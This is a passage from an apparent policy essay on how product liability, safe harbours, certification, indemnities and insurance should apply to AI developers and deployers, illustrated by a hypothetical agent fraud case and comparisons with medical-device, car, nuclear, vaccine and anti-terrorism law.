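Developers are usually seen as best placed to prevent harm. In its model product liability bill, the Future of Life Institute reasons that frontier developers have almost exclusive access to the design choices, training data and test results that determine whether a model is safe. In *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, Trout (2025) sees growing agreement among scholars, with many caveats, that developers can prevent losses more cheaply than users can. The caveats matter in Hale's case, where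 Modelco might spend millions making its model harder to redirect, while Parcelco could have stopped the fraud by having an employee approve payment demands.

A certificate is most useful when the firm that holds it controls the precautions it covers, so one system may need several certificates. Modelco's would cover the model's resistance to misuse, Portway's would cover the extra training and the tools it connected, and Parcelco's would cover the agent's permissions and the human checks. Portway's certifier would have to repeat Modelco's tests only if the extra training might have weakened the safeguards.

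Cases are harder when a certificate is missing or no longer describes the system. For simplicity, we assume that Parcelco itself adapts the system and can afford up to $100 million in damages, while Modelco can afford the damages from any of the frauds.

### A certified model in an uncertified deployment

Modelco's certifier finds that the model resists most attempts to redirect it, and warns customers not to let agents email strangers without approval. Parcelco, which has no certificate, lets its agents do this anyway, so it now controls most of the remaining risk.

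A licence for developers would not help, because Modelco already meets its conditions. A licence for deployers would keep the agent offline until someone had checked its access to email, but assessing every customer of every developer is too expensive for ordinary uses.

A safe harbour that protects only Modelco leaves Hale with a claim against the right company, Parcelco, which can easily pay her $40,000. But if 10,000 people each lost that much, their claims would total $400 million against a company with $100 million, and they would recover at most a quarter of their losses. Extending the protection to Parcelco because it used a certified model would be worse, since neither company would then have much financial reason to restrict the agent's email.

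Heavier liability for uncertified deployers works best in Parcelco's case. It makes the deployer pay for harm, and the deployer is the company that can remove the risk most cheaply. Parcelco also has enough money to pay damages, so it has reason to take the threat of liability seriously.

### A certified deployer with an uncertified model

Suppose Parcelco is certified but rents its model from Sprig, which is not certified and could pay at most $50 million. Sprig controls how easily outsiders can redirect the model. Parcelco can limit the damage by restricting what the agent may do, and its certifier can test the finished agent from the outside. But an update from Sprig could make those tests obsolete, so the certificate should require Sprig to announce updates and Parcelco to retest after each one.

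Licensing is the bluntest solution, because it would stop Sprig from selling the model at all. A narrower rule could ban uncertified models only in high-risk settings, such as hospitals.

A safe harbour for Parcelco would leave Hale to sue Sprig. She could collect from it, but 10,000 victims could not collect in full. A legislature could prevent this shortfall by protecting a certified deployer only if its supplier is certified or carries enough insurance. Heavier liability for Sprig would have a limited effect because Sprig has so little to lose. Scherer would make everyone who sells or operates an uncertified system jointly liable. Parcelco might then be liable despite its certificate, which would give it a strong reason to choose another supplier.

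### A deployer that removes safeguards

In the last case, both companies are certified, but Modelco's fraud filter keeps blocking genuine invoices, so Parcelco turns it off. Parcelco made that decision, but Modelco also had some control because it decided how easy the filter would be to remove. Modelco can also notice the change and suspend the account if it hosts the model, but not if it has published the weights.

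Parcelco should lose its safe harbour at once, because its certificate describes a system that no longer exists. Modelco's case is less clear. If developers escaped all liability whenever a customer removed a safeguard, they would have a reason to make safeguards easy to remove. Modelco could sell more to customers who disliked the filter without bearing any of the risk. It should therefore keep its protection only if its certifier tested how easily customers can disable the safeguards and found the arrangements adequate.

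Heavier liability for Parcelco would deter it from turning off the filter casually, but would do little about an anonymous user with no assets who strips the safeguards from a downloaded model. For models that are dangerous without safeguards, only requiring a licence before the weights are released addresses this risk.

### Indemnities and disclaimers

Companies can rearrange much of this by contract. In a disclaimer, a seller refuses responsibility to its buyer for certain losses. In an indemnity, one party promises to reimburse another for what the other has to pay. Neither binds Hale, but an indemnity could make Parcelco bear her whole $40,000 even if the jury assigned Parcelco only 15% of the blame.

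The Future of Life Institute's bill includes a proposed finding that frontier developers routinely use contracts to shift liability to businesses with little ability to test the model or make it safe. The finding is a campaign group's argument for its own bill rather than a survey of contracts, but it is consistent with the standard terms that Dickinson Wright describes. A bank might negotiate better terms, but a delivery company would probably have to accept what it was offered.

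An indemnity that makes Parcelco reimburse Modelco is sensible if Parcelco ignored a clear warning about email access. But the same indemnity would make Parcelco pay for faults inside the model, which it could neither see nor fix.

Contracts also shift small losses much more completely than large ones. Parcelco's indemnity covers all of a $40,000 judgment. But Parcelco has only $100 million, so on a $400 million judgment, Modelco would have to pay the other $300 million.

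### The Blackburn draft

On March 18, 2026, Senator Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, released a discussion draft of the TRUMP AMERICA AI Act, which her office's *Blackburn Releases Discussion Draft of National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2026) presents as a single federal rulebook. According to Barnes & Thornburg's *Proposed Senate Bill Could Bring Sweeping Changes To AI Liability, Section 230* (2026), courts could not enforce contract terms that waive rights or unreasonably limit liability. A deployer that substantially modified a system, or intentionally misused it, would be liable as if it were the developer. If the developer and deployer both contributed to the harm, they would be jointly and severally liable. Blackburn had not formally introduced the draft when the law firm wrote on March 24.

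A separate title of the draft would also create something close to a licence. Developers of advanced systems would have to take part in an Energy Department evaluation programme and could not deploy a system until they met the programme's requirements, according to the *TRUMP AMERICA AI Act Section-by-Section* from Senator Blackburn's office. Refusing to take part could cost a developer at least $1 million a day.

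The same summary describes the draft's liability rules in almost the same words the Senate Judiciary Committee uses for the AI LEAD Act, the earlier bill from Senators Durbin and Hawley. That bill's text is therefore a useful guide to what the rules might mean in practice, although Blackburn's wording could differ.

The U.S. Senate's *AI LEAD Act* (2025) defines a substantial modification as a deliberate change by a deployer that alters the system's purpose, function, design or manner of use and that the developer neither authorised nor reasonably anticipated. A change that only reduces risk does not count.

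This definition handles the removal of safeguards badly. If Modelco supplied the switch that turns off the fraud filter, it authorised the change. If Modelco published the weights, it could easily have anticipated that someone would retrain the model. Either way, Parcelco could argue that it had made no substantial modification. Hale would then have to show intentional misuse, perhaps by citing contract terms that required customers to leave the filter on.

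The Future of Life Institute's bill handles this better. The developer remains liable as the manufacturer after a foreseeable change, but the deployer is also jointly and severally liable to the extent that its own conduct caused the harm, so Hale could sue both companies.

The AI LEAD Act is also lenient towards careless deployers. A court must dismiss a deployer from the case if the developer is present and able to pay, and the deployer has neither modified nor misused the system. If Modelco sold its model for sending customer emails, Parcelco's use of it without requiring approval might not count as misuse. Hale could still sue Parcelco for negligence under state law, because the Act displaces only state laws that conflict with it.

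The rule on joint liability is unclear. The Act makes each company "jointly and severally liable for the portion of harm caused by that person's conduct". "Jointly and severally liable" usually means that each company can be made to pay for the whole harm, but the rest of the phrase suggests that each owes only its own portion. Modelco, with 5% of the blame, would owe Hale $2,000 if liability is limited to its portion, but could owe the full $40,000 if it is not.

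The ban on waivers leaves a similar gap because it may not cover indemnities. An indemnity doesn't take away Hale's right to sue Modelco or reduce what Modelco owes her. It only determines which company bears the cost afterwards, so a court might decide that it neither waives a right nor limits liability. The Future of Life Institute's bill removes this doubt by voiding any term that requires another company in the supply chain to indemnify a frontier developer. If Blackburn wants developers to bear the final cost, the draft should include an equally explicit rule.

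### When the developer raises its price

Even a complete ban on indemnities might achieve less than its supporters expect, because Modelco could charge more for its model instead. Tsoy analyses a market with one provider and several competing customers to show when this would happen.

In Tsoy's model, the provider first decides how much safety work to do, then negotiates a fee with each customer separately. The customers add their own safety work and decide how much to sell. In the basic version, only customers pay for accidents. The example is a group of travel agencies whose chatbots might give bad legal advice about cancelling a booking.

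A customer's cost for each unit it sells is

a + b / (k + n^ρ)^β

where a is the cost with a perfectly trained model, b is the size of the avoidable accident costs, k is the customer's own safety work and n is the provider's. The exponent ρ lies between 0 and 1 because general safety training only partly carries over to a customer's particular task. The exponent β determines how quickly accidents fall as safety work increases.

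A simplified version with invented numbers shows how the incentives work. Eight delivery companies use Modelco's model. Modelco can supply u units of safety to all eight at once for $u² million, and each company can add its own units for $1 million each. A company with s units in total has accident costs of $100/s million a year. Its combined safety and accident costs are lowest at ten units, so if Modelco supplies fewer than ten, the company will add the rest.

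Each unit from Modelco saves the eight companies $8 million between them. The industry would do best if Modelco supplied four units, because a fifth would cost $9 million. But if the fees give Modelco only half of the savings, or $4 million a unit, it will supply only two, and each customer will add the remaining eight units itself. The agents will be just as safe, but the industry will spend $68 million on safety instead of $64 million.

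The customers would gain by jointly paying Modelco to do more safety work, but they don't, because each negotiates its own fee after the work is finished. If there were so many customers that Modelco did all the safety work, its underinvestment could also leave the agents less safe, because nobody else would make up the shortfall.

This affects the choice of whom to certify. If a regulator required four units from Modelco, the customers would gain $8 million and Modelco would lose $4 million, but the agents would be no safer, because customers would do less themselves. The requirement improves safety only if it exceeds the ten units that customers would reach anyway. If the regulator wants 12 units and there are eight customers, imposing the standard on them costs $84 million in total, against $144 million if Modelco does all the work. With 20 customers, imposing it on Modelco is cheaper,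 at $144 million against $165 million. Certifying the developer therefore makes more sense for a widely used model than for one with a few specialised customers.

Tsoy then considers a version where the provider is liable too, and customers pay by use and negotiate both the fee and their own safety work. If the law only moves part of the existing accident costs from customers to the provider, fees rise by the same amount. In the example, each delivery company has $10 million of accident costs. If the law moved $4 million of that to Modelco, Modelco would raise that company's fee by $4 million, and safety work and profits would stay the same.

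New liability leads companies to do more safety work if that work can prevent most of the extra cost. If most of the cost is unavoidable, they may do less, because the business has become less profitable.

Letting Hale sue would mostly create new liability. If no court would currently make either company pay her, they have no existing cost to shift between them. Her right to sue can therefore still make a difference under Tsoy's result, which suggests that once she has that right, it matters less which company she can sue, provided both can pay and can bargain over the risk.

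That condition fails for disasters, which Tsoy's model excludes, and for these it matters a great deal whether the liable company can pay. If an accident did $1 billion of harm, making Parcelco liable would expose it to a loss of only $100 million. Making Modelco liable instead would expose it to the full $1 billion, and no change in fees could offset the difference.

### Insurers as private regulators

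Insurers may also bear some of the cost, which gives them a reason to inspect the companies they cover. Car insurers developed crash tests long before the federal road safety agency did, and lobbied for compulsory airbags. But insurance can also make people less careful because someone else will pay, which economists call moral hazard. Trout, who works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, asks when insurers' efforts outweigh that loss of care. The company has an interest in the answer but did not fund the research.

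Insurance can improve matters only if developers currently take too little care. Trout thinks they do, especially with catastrophic risks. Safety research has high upfront costs, and rivals share the benefits. Companies are racing for market share, and an accident at one could damage the reputation of all. The developer that moves fastest may also be the one that most underestimates the danger. Trout thinks insurers have much less to correct for small, frequent accidents, partly because a company that keeps harming its customers will lose them.

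A shortage of assets is less of a reason to insure the largest developers than small ones. Trout estimates that commercial insurers could cover at most about $20 billion for one company. Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon could pay that themselves, so insurance would do little to make them more careful about a loss of this size. It would do more for small developers, whose assets are mostly staff and intangible property that would be hard to sell if the company failed.

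Whether insurers would actually reduce harm depends on several conditions:

- The policyholders should be a few large companies, because inspecting thousands of small ones costs too much.
- The policies should cover large losses, so that the insurer cannot afford to wait for accidents and learn from them.
- The law should be stable and make liability clear and preferably strict. Otherwise an insurer may find it cheaper to help its client avoid blame than to prevent harm.
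- The insurer should be a specialist, ideally a mutual, which is an insurer owned by its policyholders.
- The market should be concentrated enough for an insurer that pays for safety research to keep most of the benefit.

The liability condition has the best evidence. Trout cites research showing that cyber insurers hired lawyers who hid damaging information about their clients' failures. A developer with such an insurer might become harder to sue without becoming any safer. Under strict liability, claimants don't have to prove carelessness, so preventing accidents becomes a better investment than hiding carelessness.

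Trout would also make developers exclusively liable for a narrow set of catastrophes, so victims could not sue anyone else. One insurer could then cover the whole risk without arguing over shares with other companies' insurers. Exclusive liability conflicts with the joint liability in the Blackburn draft and the Future of Life Institute's bill. Deployers would also no longer face the threat of lawsuits over those catastrophes, so dangerous deployments would need some other check, such as certification.

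### What insurance covered in late 2025

Trout describes three common types of policy that might cover harm from AI. Technology errors and omissions insurance may pay when a negligently built AI agent gives wrong information or makes a financial transaction that breaches a contract. Commercial general liability insurance may pay when an AI component in a physical product injures someone or damages property. A few cyber policies may pay when an agent creates a security weakness.

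Hale's loss was purely financial, so a general liability policy would be a poor fit. Errors and omissions insurance seems more likely to cover the loss, although the insurer might argue that the fraudster caused it.

Few policies mentioned AI explicitly at the time. Brokers generally expected existing policies to cover most AI losses seen so far, and courts tend to read ambiguous wording in the policyholder's favour. Insurers worried about "silent AI", meaning AI risks they had covered without intending to, and began writing exclusions. Trout cites a November 2025 notice that Verisk, which drafts standard policy wording for American insurers, would introduce new general liability exclusions for generative AI. Such an exclusion in Modelco's policy could leave Modelco paying for an accident it had assumed was insured.

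Catastrophes were already largely uninsured. Trout considers it almost certain that existing policies exclude war-like acts, nuclear and radiological harm, and critical infrastructure failures. Policies also limit what the insurer pays for any single wrongful act, however many people sue. If Modelco's policy had a $5 million limit and its insurer traced all 10,000 frauds to one flaw in the model, the insurance would cover $500 of each victim's $40,000 loss.

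### Could compulsory insurance replace certification?

Trout's main proposal is compulsory insurance for a few leading developers, covering only catastrophic risks. The scheme would encourage them to form a specialist insurer or a mutual, as American nuclear operators have done for some of their risks. It would also bar pure captives, which are insurers owned by the company they insure. If Modelco bought cover from its own subsidiary, nobody outside the group would have a reason to check its safety.

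Compulsory insurance has a clear advantage over certification because an insurer has to pay if it misjudges a client, while a certifier collects the same fee whether or not its client later causes an accident. An insurer can also charge riskier developers more instead of just passing or failing them, which would give developers a reason to keep improving after they had met the minimum standard.

But insurers care only about losses they might have to cover. If courts decide that developers owe no duty to strangers like Hale, losses like hers will not affect Modelco's premium, however many people suffer them. Trout makes a similar point about harm from interactions among many AI agents, where victims may be unable to prove which developer caused it. A certifier can test for such dangers even if nobody would be liable for the harm.

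The limit on cover distorts incentives more. Suppose a developer has a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of causing $10 trillion of harm, and its insurer would pay at most $20 billion. A precaution that halves the chance would save the insurer an average of $10 million a year. If the precaution cost $50 million, the insurer would have no financial reason to demand it, even though it would prevent an average of $5 billion of harm a year. A government could require the precaution as a condition of certification.

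Insurers may also misjudge the risk. Trout reviewed terrorism, nuclear, pandemic and cyber insurance and found that insurers can generally price known dangers, even when the odds are uncertain, but struggle with dangers nobody has identified. Competition can make this worse, because an insurer may underprice a risk to win customers. To price the risk more accurately, an insurer would have to send experts to examine the developer's models and safety arrangements, which is most of what a certifier does. Insurance therefore seems more likely to create demand for good certificates than to replace them.

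Making insurance compulsory would also turn the insurer into a licensing authority. If the only specialist insurer refused to cover Sprig, Sprig would have to close. If that insurer were a mutual owned by Modelco and other large developers, Sprig's competitors would have decided to refuse it. A scheme like Trout's would need public rules on when the insurer may refuse cover, and a regulator to hear appeals.

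## How product-liability law treats approved products

Long before anyone proposed a safe harbour for AI, lawmakers and judges had to decide how much weight a product's official approval should carry in court. In some industries the jury considers approval alongside the other evidence, while in others approval ends the victim's case or sends the victim to a public fund for compensation.

| Product | Official step | Effect on an injured person's claim |
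|---|---|---|
| Most products | The maker complies with any safety rules that apply | The jury may consider compliance but can still find a defect |
| Medical device, full review | The regulator approves the exact design and label | Most claims fail unless the maker broke federal requirements |
| Medical device, lighter review | The regulator finds the device equivalent to an older one | Most claims survive |
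| Car | The maker certifies its own compliance | Claims survive unless they would defeat a federal policy |
| Anti-terrorism technology | The government designates or certifies the product | After a terrorist attack, a cap limits the claim or a strong defence defeats it |
| Nuclear reactor | The regulator licenses the plant | Victims of a serious accident need not prove fault, but a cap limits the total |
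| Childhood vaccine | The regulator licenses the vaccine | A public fund pays, and design claims fail |

### Compliance as evidence

American courts ordinarily treat safety rules as minimum standards. Section 4 of the *Restatement (Third) of Torts: Products Liability* applies this principle to defects in design and warnings. The American Law Institute, a body of judges, professors and practising lawyers, published the Restatement in 1998, and courts often follow it but are not bound by it. Under section 4, a product that breaks a safety rule is defective, while the jury should take compliance into account but may still find a compliant product defective.

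Both halves of the rule cover only the risks that the safety requirement aims to reduce. Suppose a law required companies to have an employee approve any demand for money by an AI agent. Parcelco's agent emailed Ruth Hale without approval, so the agent would be defective, and she would not need an expert to describe a safer design. Complying with a rule on storing customers' passwords would hardly help Parcelco against a claim over fraud.

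Critics of the tort system wanted compliance with regulations to count for more, according to *Regulatory Standards and Products Liability*, but the Restatement's drafters largely kept the courts' existing approach. The critics have a point when a regulator has studied the same risk recently and in depth. But rules go out of date while products stay in use. Virginia Brooks sued Beech Aircraft after her husband died in 1988 in a 1968 plane that had no shoulder harnesses. Justice Ransom of the New Mexico Supreme Court held that she could prove a design defect without showing that the plane had violated any regulation.

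Pennsylvania gives compliance even less weight. In a 2023 case, its Supreme Court kept evidence of compliance with industry and government standards out of strict liability trials, so a manufacturer there can't tell the jury that its product met a standard, even one that every competitor follows. Justice Mundy (2023) announced the judgment, but no single set of reasons won a majority.

California's SB 813 treats AI audits roughly as the Restatement treats regulatory compliance. But the Restatement's approach is meant for rules written by a legislature or agency, and few binding rules govern how an AI system must behave. Modelco would often be complying only with promises it wrote itself, and a jury has much less reason to respect those.

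### The two routes for medical devices

Congress passed the Medical Device Amendments in 1976, after investigators linked a contraceptive device called the Dalkon Shield to deaths and serious infections. The law stops states from imposing on a device any requirement that is "different from, or in addition to" the federal ones. It also sorts devices into three classes by risk. Class I includes elastic bandages, Class II includes powered wheelchairs, and Class III includes pacemakers and replacement heart valves.

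A new Class III device needs full premarket approval from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), unless the FDA finds it "substantially equivalent" to a device that is exempt. The FDA spends an average of 1,200 hours on each application for full approval, compared with about 20 hours on an equivalence review. In 2005 it granted full approval to 32 devices and allowed 3,148 onto the market through equivalence review, according to the Supreme Court's opinion in *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008).

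The Supreme Court considered the FDA's lighter route to market before the stricter one. Lora Lohr needed emergency surgery after her Medtronic pacemaker failed. In *Medtronic v. Lohr* (1996), the Court let her claims go ahead because the FDA had checked only that the pacemaker resembled older ones. The agency had never decided that the design was safe, so a jury's verdict would not contradict an FDA finding.

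The Supreme Court ruled 8–1 that the FDA's full approval of a Medtronic balloon catheter barred Charles Riegel's claims about its design, testing and labelling. The catheter had burst in his coronary artery during surgery, and he needed an emergency bypass. Its label warned against using it in arteries like his and against inflating it beyond eight atmospheres, but his doctor had inflated it to ten. The Court held that full approval imposed federal requirements on the device, and that a successful negligence or strict liability claim would add a state requirement to them, which federal law prohibits.

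The Court also thought juries were badly placed to second-guess the FDA. The agency weighs a device's benefits against its risks, and it once approved a heart pump for children even though fewer than half of those who used it survived. A jury sees only the patient who was hurt, not those who benefited. Justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg dissented, arguing that Congress had meant to displace state approval schemes such as California's, not lawsuits. Congress had created no other source of compensation for people injured by approved devices, and she found it hard to believe that it would take away their only one without saying so.

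One kind of claim survives full FDA approval. A state may let victims sue a manufacturer for departing from what the FDA approved, because the state duty then matches the federal one. If a federal agency had approved Modelco's model in the same way, Hale could not argue that the approved design was careless. But she could sue over a change Modelco made without permission if it made the model easier to redirect.

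### Why the product has to stay still

Ball's proposed immunity for certified AI developers and California's original "certification shield" both resemble the protection for fully approved medical devices. But unlike an AI developer, the manufacturer of an approved device may not make any change that affects safety without the FDA's permission. The device that injures a patient is therefore the one the FDA examined, and the manufacturer could not lawfully have sold the safer version that a jury might prefer.

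In June 2026, the U.S. Supreme Court relied on the same point in *Monsanto Co. v. Durnell*. John Durnell had used the weedkiller Roundup for about 20 years and developed non-Hodgkin's lymphoma. A Missouri jury awarded him $1.25 million because the label carried no cancer warning. The Court threw out that claim. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) had approved the label without a warning, and Monsanto had to use the approved label until the agency accepted a new one. A state duty to add a warning would have conflicted with that requirement.

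Modelco faces no such conflict. It can add a fraud filter immediately without asking permission, and the voluntary certification schemes would not prevent it. A legislature could create the conflict by freezing each licensed model, but that would do more harm than good. A 1,200-hour assessment would take one reviewer about 30 working weeks, while Modelco updates its model every week and would have to leave known security holes open while it waited.

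*Durnell* also shows that approval can block a claim for a long time while the science is in dispute. The EPA has concluded since 1991 that glyphosate, the chemical in Roundup, is unlikely to cause cancer in people. The International Agency for Research on Cancer classified it as a probable carcinogen in 2015, and in 2022 a federal appeals court set aside the EPA's latest decision on glyphosate. The Supreme Court majority answered that manufacturers must report new evidence, that anyone can petition the EPA, and that the EPA must review each pesticide at least every 15 years. A 15-year cycle may suit a chemical whose composition does not change, but it would be far too long for AI.

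Christopher Seeger, a lawyer for the proposed class of Roundup claimants, said that a $7.25 billion settlement would pay victims regardless of the ruling (Western Ag Network, *SCOTUS Blocks State Lawsuits Over Roundup Cancer Warnings*). Monsanto agreed to the settlement while it still risked losing in court. Manufacturers of similar products will now have less reason to settle.

### One word in a federal bill

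In *SCOTUS Rules FIFRA Preempts State Failure-to-Warn Claims for Roundup Cancer Warnings*, Hjelmaas (2026) expects companies to rely on *Durnell* wherever a statute combines official approval with a similar pre-emption clause. Several federal labelling laws already have nearly identical wording, which an AI licensing law could easily copy.

Although the clause in the device law does not mention lawsuits, the Court read "requirement" to include the duties that judges enforce through negligence and strict liability. It rejected the Riegels' argument that such duties are too general to be requirements for devices. Justice John Paul Stevens, who agreed with the result, wrote that nobody fully appreciated the clause's significance until many years after Congress enacted it.

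Ordinary negligence claims would probably survive the July text of the FRONTIER Act. But a developer could argue, much as Medtronic did about its catheter, that a verdict requiring more testing is a new auditing obligation of the kind the text forbids states to impose. The bill does not approve models, which weakens that argument considerably. If Congress intends private claims for compensation to survive, it could avoid years of litigation by saying so in the bill.

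### What manufacturers did with the protection

In *Responses to Liability Immunization* (2020), Elissa Gentry and Benjamin McMichael used *Riegel* as a natural experiment. The ruling immediately made full approval more valuable, especially for manufacturers of products that attract many lawsuits. Gentry and McMichael found that approvals in high-risk categories rose relative to those in low-risk categories, as expected if firms respond to liability. Doctors also changed how they used devices, in a way consistent with liability shifting from manufacturers to them.

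The result supports a basic assumption of safe harbours, that firms will go through a demanding review to get legal protection. It does not show whether patients gained, because more approvals of risky devices could mean more lives saved, more injuries or both. The change in doctors' behaviour also has a parallel in AI, because protecting only Modelco would leave Parcelco as the obvious company to sue.

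Parker Rogers studied the opposite change, in which the FDA moves a type of device to a lower class, making approval easier but exposing the manufacturer to more lawsuits. Rogers compared device types that moved with others that did not. An early account, ProMarket's *For the FDA Fewer Regulations Can Create Safer Products* (2023), reports that when devices moved from Class III to Class II, hospitalisations linked to them rose, but deaths and life-threatening events did not change. It also reports that when devices moved from Class II to Class I, serious adverse events fell and patents mentioned safety improvements more often.

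In the latest draft of *Regulating the Innovators*, Rogers (2025) finds that severe adverse events did not rise overall, and that they fell for mature technologies and where manufacturers faced more liability. This is more cautious than the result in slides from an earlier version, which put the overall fall in severe events at 25%. Rogers named legal liability as the likely mechanism for that fall.

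These results are evidence against removing liability just because someone has checked a product, but weaker evidence for relying on liability alone to control frontier AI. The FDA picks devices to reclassify partly because their records look safe, and each reclassification changes both the review and the liability, which makes the two effects hard to separate. The fall in injuries was also concentrated in mature technologies, and frontier AI is not mature. Hospitalisations rose after devices moved out of Class III, which suggests that lawsuits did not fully replace the strictest review.

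### Cars

Car manufacturers certify that their own vehicles meet federal safety standards. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration writes the standards but does not approve a model before sale. It tests a sample of cars afterwards and can order a recall. Under the 1966 statute behind this system, complying with a federal standard does not exempt anyone from liability under common law.

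Despite that sentence, the claim in *Geier v. American Honda* (2000) failed. Alexis Geier was badly hurt when her 1987 Honda Accord hit a tree. The car had seat belts but no airbag, and she argued that the lack of an airbag made the design defective. At the time, federal rules required manufacturers to fit airbags or other automatic restraints in only a share of their new cars, which rose over several years. The government had chosen to phase in a mix of devices to keep costs down, learn which ones worked and win over a sceptical public.

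In *Geier v. American Honda* (2000), the Supreme Court held by five votes to four that a state duty to install airbags would have defeated the federal policy of gradually introducing a mix of passive restraints. Geier lost even though the statute preserved common-law claims. The Court limited that ruling in *Williamson v. Mazda* (2011). Federal rules had let Mazda choose between a lap belt and a lap-and-shoulder belt for one of the rear seats, but the Court allowed the claim to proceed because giving manufacturers that choice was not an important aim of the rule.

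The European Union relies on the same kind of self-certification for most high-risk AI systems. In the United States, the FRONTIER Act would let large developers write their own safety frameworks. If Hale sued a developer, it might cite *Geier* and argue that Congress wanted firms to experiment with different safeguards, so a jury may not require a particular one. Hale would have a good answer in *Williamson* unless Congress or the agency makes clear that variety is an important aim and not just a convenience.

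Self-certification works for cars partly because the standards describe tests that anyone can repeat. An engineer drives a car into a barrier at a set speed and measures the forces on a dummy. If the manufacturer lied or made a mistake, the government can find out by buying and testing the same model. Nobody has an equivalent test for an AI agent that a fraudster is trying to redirect, so the manufacturer's certification provides less assurance.

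### Anti-terrorism technology

After the attacks of September 11, 2001, companies that made products such as bomb detectors feared that one failure could bankrupt them. Congress passed the SAFETY Act in 2002 to reassure them. The Department of Homeland Security reviews a product and can give its seller two levels of protection.

At the first level, designation, the seller must carry the insurance that the department requires, and its liability after a terrorist attack cannot exceed that amount. Victims have to sue in federal court and cannot get punitive damages. Suppose the department requires $50 million of insurance for a designated scanner, and the scanner misses a bomb that does $800 million of harm. If all the victims won, they could collect about 6% of their losses from the seller.

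The second level, certification, requires the department to find that the product will perform as intended, meets the seller's specifications and is safe for its intended use. A court then presumes that the seller has the defence normally available to contractors who build equipment to the government's design. Victims can defeat the presumption only by proving that the seller committed fraud or wilful misconduct in giving the department information. A seller that was only careless in designing the product would escape liability altogether.

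Designation is the better model for AI because it links the limit on liability to insurance that can pay at least some victims. The first version of California's SB 813 was closer to certification, but it used private certifiers and did not require insurance.

Congress kept the SAFETY Act's protection narrow in ways that would be hard to copy. The Department of Homeland Security reviews a product for a particular job, such as finding explosives in luggage, and a significant change to the product can end the protection. It also applies only if the department's Secretary decides that an attack was an act of terrorism. After a gunman killed dozens of people at a Las Vegas concert in 2017, the hotel company MGM asked courts to rule that the Act protected it because its security contractor held a certification. The department had not declared the shooting an act of terrorism, and MGM later settled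 with the victims for up to $800 million.

A general-purpose model has no single use for an official to test. A legislature could still certify narrower systems, such as one that only screens DNA orders for dangerous sequences. The liability protection should end if the developer sells the same system for another use.

### Nuclear power

In the 1950s, private insurers could not cover a major nuclear accident, and companies would not build reactors without insurance. The Price–Anderson Act of 1957 limited the companies' liability but also ensured there would be money for victims. Each large power plant must now carry $500 million of private insurance. If an accident costs more, the owner of every reactor in the country must pay up to about $158 million per reactor, in instalments.

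With about 95 reactors, the two layers come to roughly $15.5 billion:

$500 million + 95 × $158 million ≈ $15.5 billion

An extra charge for legal costs brings the total to about $16 billion. Liability is capped at that amount, though the Act commits Congress to consider further help. If the Nuclear Regulatory Commission declares an accident serious enough, the operator gives up defences such as having taken reasonable care, so victims in effect have a strict liability claim. The policy covers anyone who might be legally responsible, including suppliers, so victims don't have to work out which company was at fault.

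In the largest American test of these rules, the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island, insurers paid only about $71 million in claims and legal costs, and the Commission never declared the accident serious enough to remove those defences. The Fukushima disaster suggests that compensation could exceed the American liability cap, since the Japanese operator has paid more than ¥10 trillion, roughly four times that limit.

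Trout's plan for leading AI developers to insure one another against catastrophes borrows heavily from Price–Anderson. The difficulty is that there are so few leading developers. If five of them each promised $158 million, as a reactor owner does, their shared layer would hold $790 million. To match the nuclear industry's $15 billion, each would have to promise $3 billion. The largest could afford that, but they would want a say over who else could join.

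Reactor owners accept responsibility for one another's accidents because the Commission licenses every plant and keeps inspectors on site. Modelco would be unwise to guarantee Sprig's damages without similar oversight. A shared pool therefore depends on licensing or something close to it, and cannot replace it.

### Vaccines

In the early 1980s, lawsuits over the whooping cough vaccine drove several manufacturers out of the market. Congress responded in 1986 by creating a public fund. People who believe that a covered vaccine injured them must first claim against the government in a special court, and they can be paid from the fund without proving that the manufacturer was careless. A tax on vaccines finances the payments, at 75 cents per dose for each disease the vaccine prevents.

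Claimants do not have to prove that a vaccine caused their injury if the injury appears in an official table, such as a severe allergic reaction within four hours of a tetanus vaccine. The fund covers medical costs and lost earnings, pays up to $250,000 for pain and suffering, and usually pays the claimant's lawyer. Since 1988 it has paid out more than $5 billion.

A claimant who is unhappy with the result of a US vaccine-injury compensation claim can reject it and sue the manufacturer, but not over the vaccine's design. The Supreme Court held in *Bruesewitz v. Wyeth* (2011) that the National Childhood Vaccine Injury Act of 1986 bars design claims. Manufacturers remain liable for badly made batches and, in some cases, for inadequate warnings.

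The federal RISE Act and Illinois's SB 3444 would copy this immunity but not the fund. A different federal law does something similar for covid vaccines. It makes manufacturers immune unless they commit wilful misconduct, and a separate programme with much stricter rules handles compensation. By mid-2025 that programme had compensated fewer than 100 of more than 13,000 covid claims, and immunity is much harder to defend when promised compensation is so rare.

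AI firms could afford a fund for ordinary fraud. A wave of 10,000 frauds like Hale's once every 20 years would cost an average of $20 million a year, which Modelco's 5,000 business customers could cover with a levy of $4,000 each a year. Hale's claim would also be easy to check, because the emails and her bank records show what happened.

Deciding which other harms to cover is harder. Vaccine officials can list the likely side effects because millions of people receive the same dose and researchers compare them with unvaccinated people. No such list exists for a model that can write emails, give medical advice and run software. A flat levy would also do nothing to make Modelco more careful, so a fund for AI would need to charge firms more when their systems caused more claims, as insurers do.

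### Doctors who follow guidelines

The closest experiment to an AI safe harbour comes from malpractice law, where several states protected doctors who followed approved guidelines. Evidence on these protections comes from a simulation in Oregon and a real programme in Maine.

In *Greatest impact of safe harbor rule may be to improve patient safety* (2014), Allen Kachalia and colleagues reviewed 266 closed malpractice claims in Oregon and reported that a safe harbour for doctors who followed guidelines would have changed the result in the doctor's favour in only 1% of them. Mello and Kachalia (2016), in *Medical Malpractice*, put the figure at under 1% in a sample of 907. Guidelines existed for only about 15% of the situations in dispute, and doctors who had followed one tended to win anyway.

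Preventing injuries offered a larger potential gain. Doctors had followed the guideline in only half of the cases where one applied. In 63.1% of the cases where they had not, reviewers thought that following it could have avoided the injury, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Medical Malpractice Safe Harbor*. That is roughly 41 injuries, or about 4.5% of all 907 claims. But the simulation could not show whether legal protection would have persuaded those doctors to follow the guidelines.

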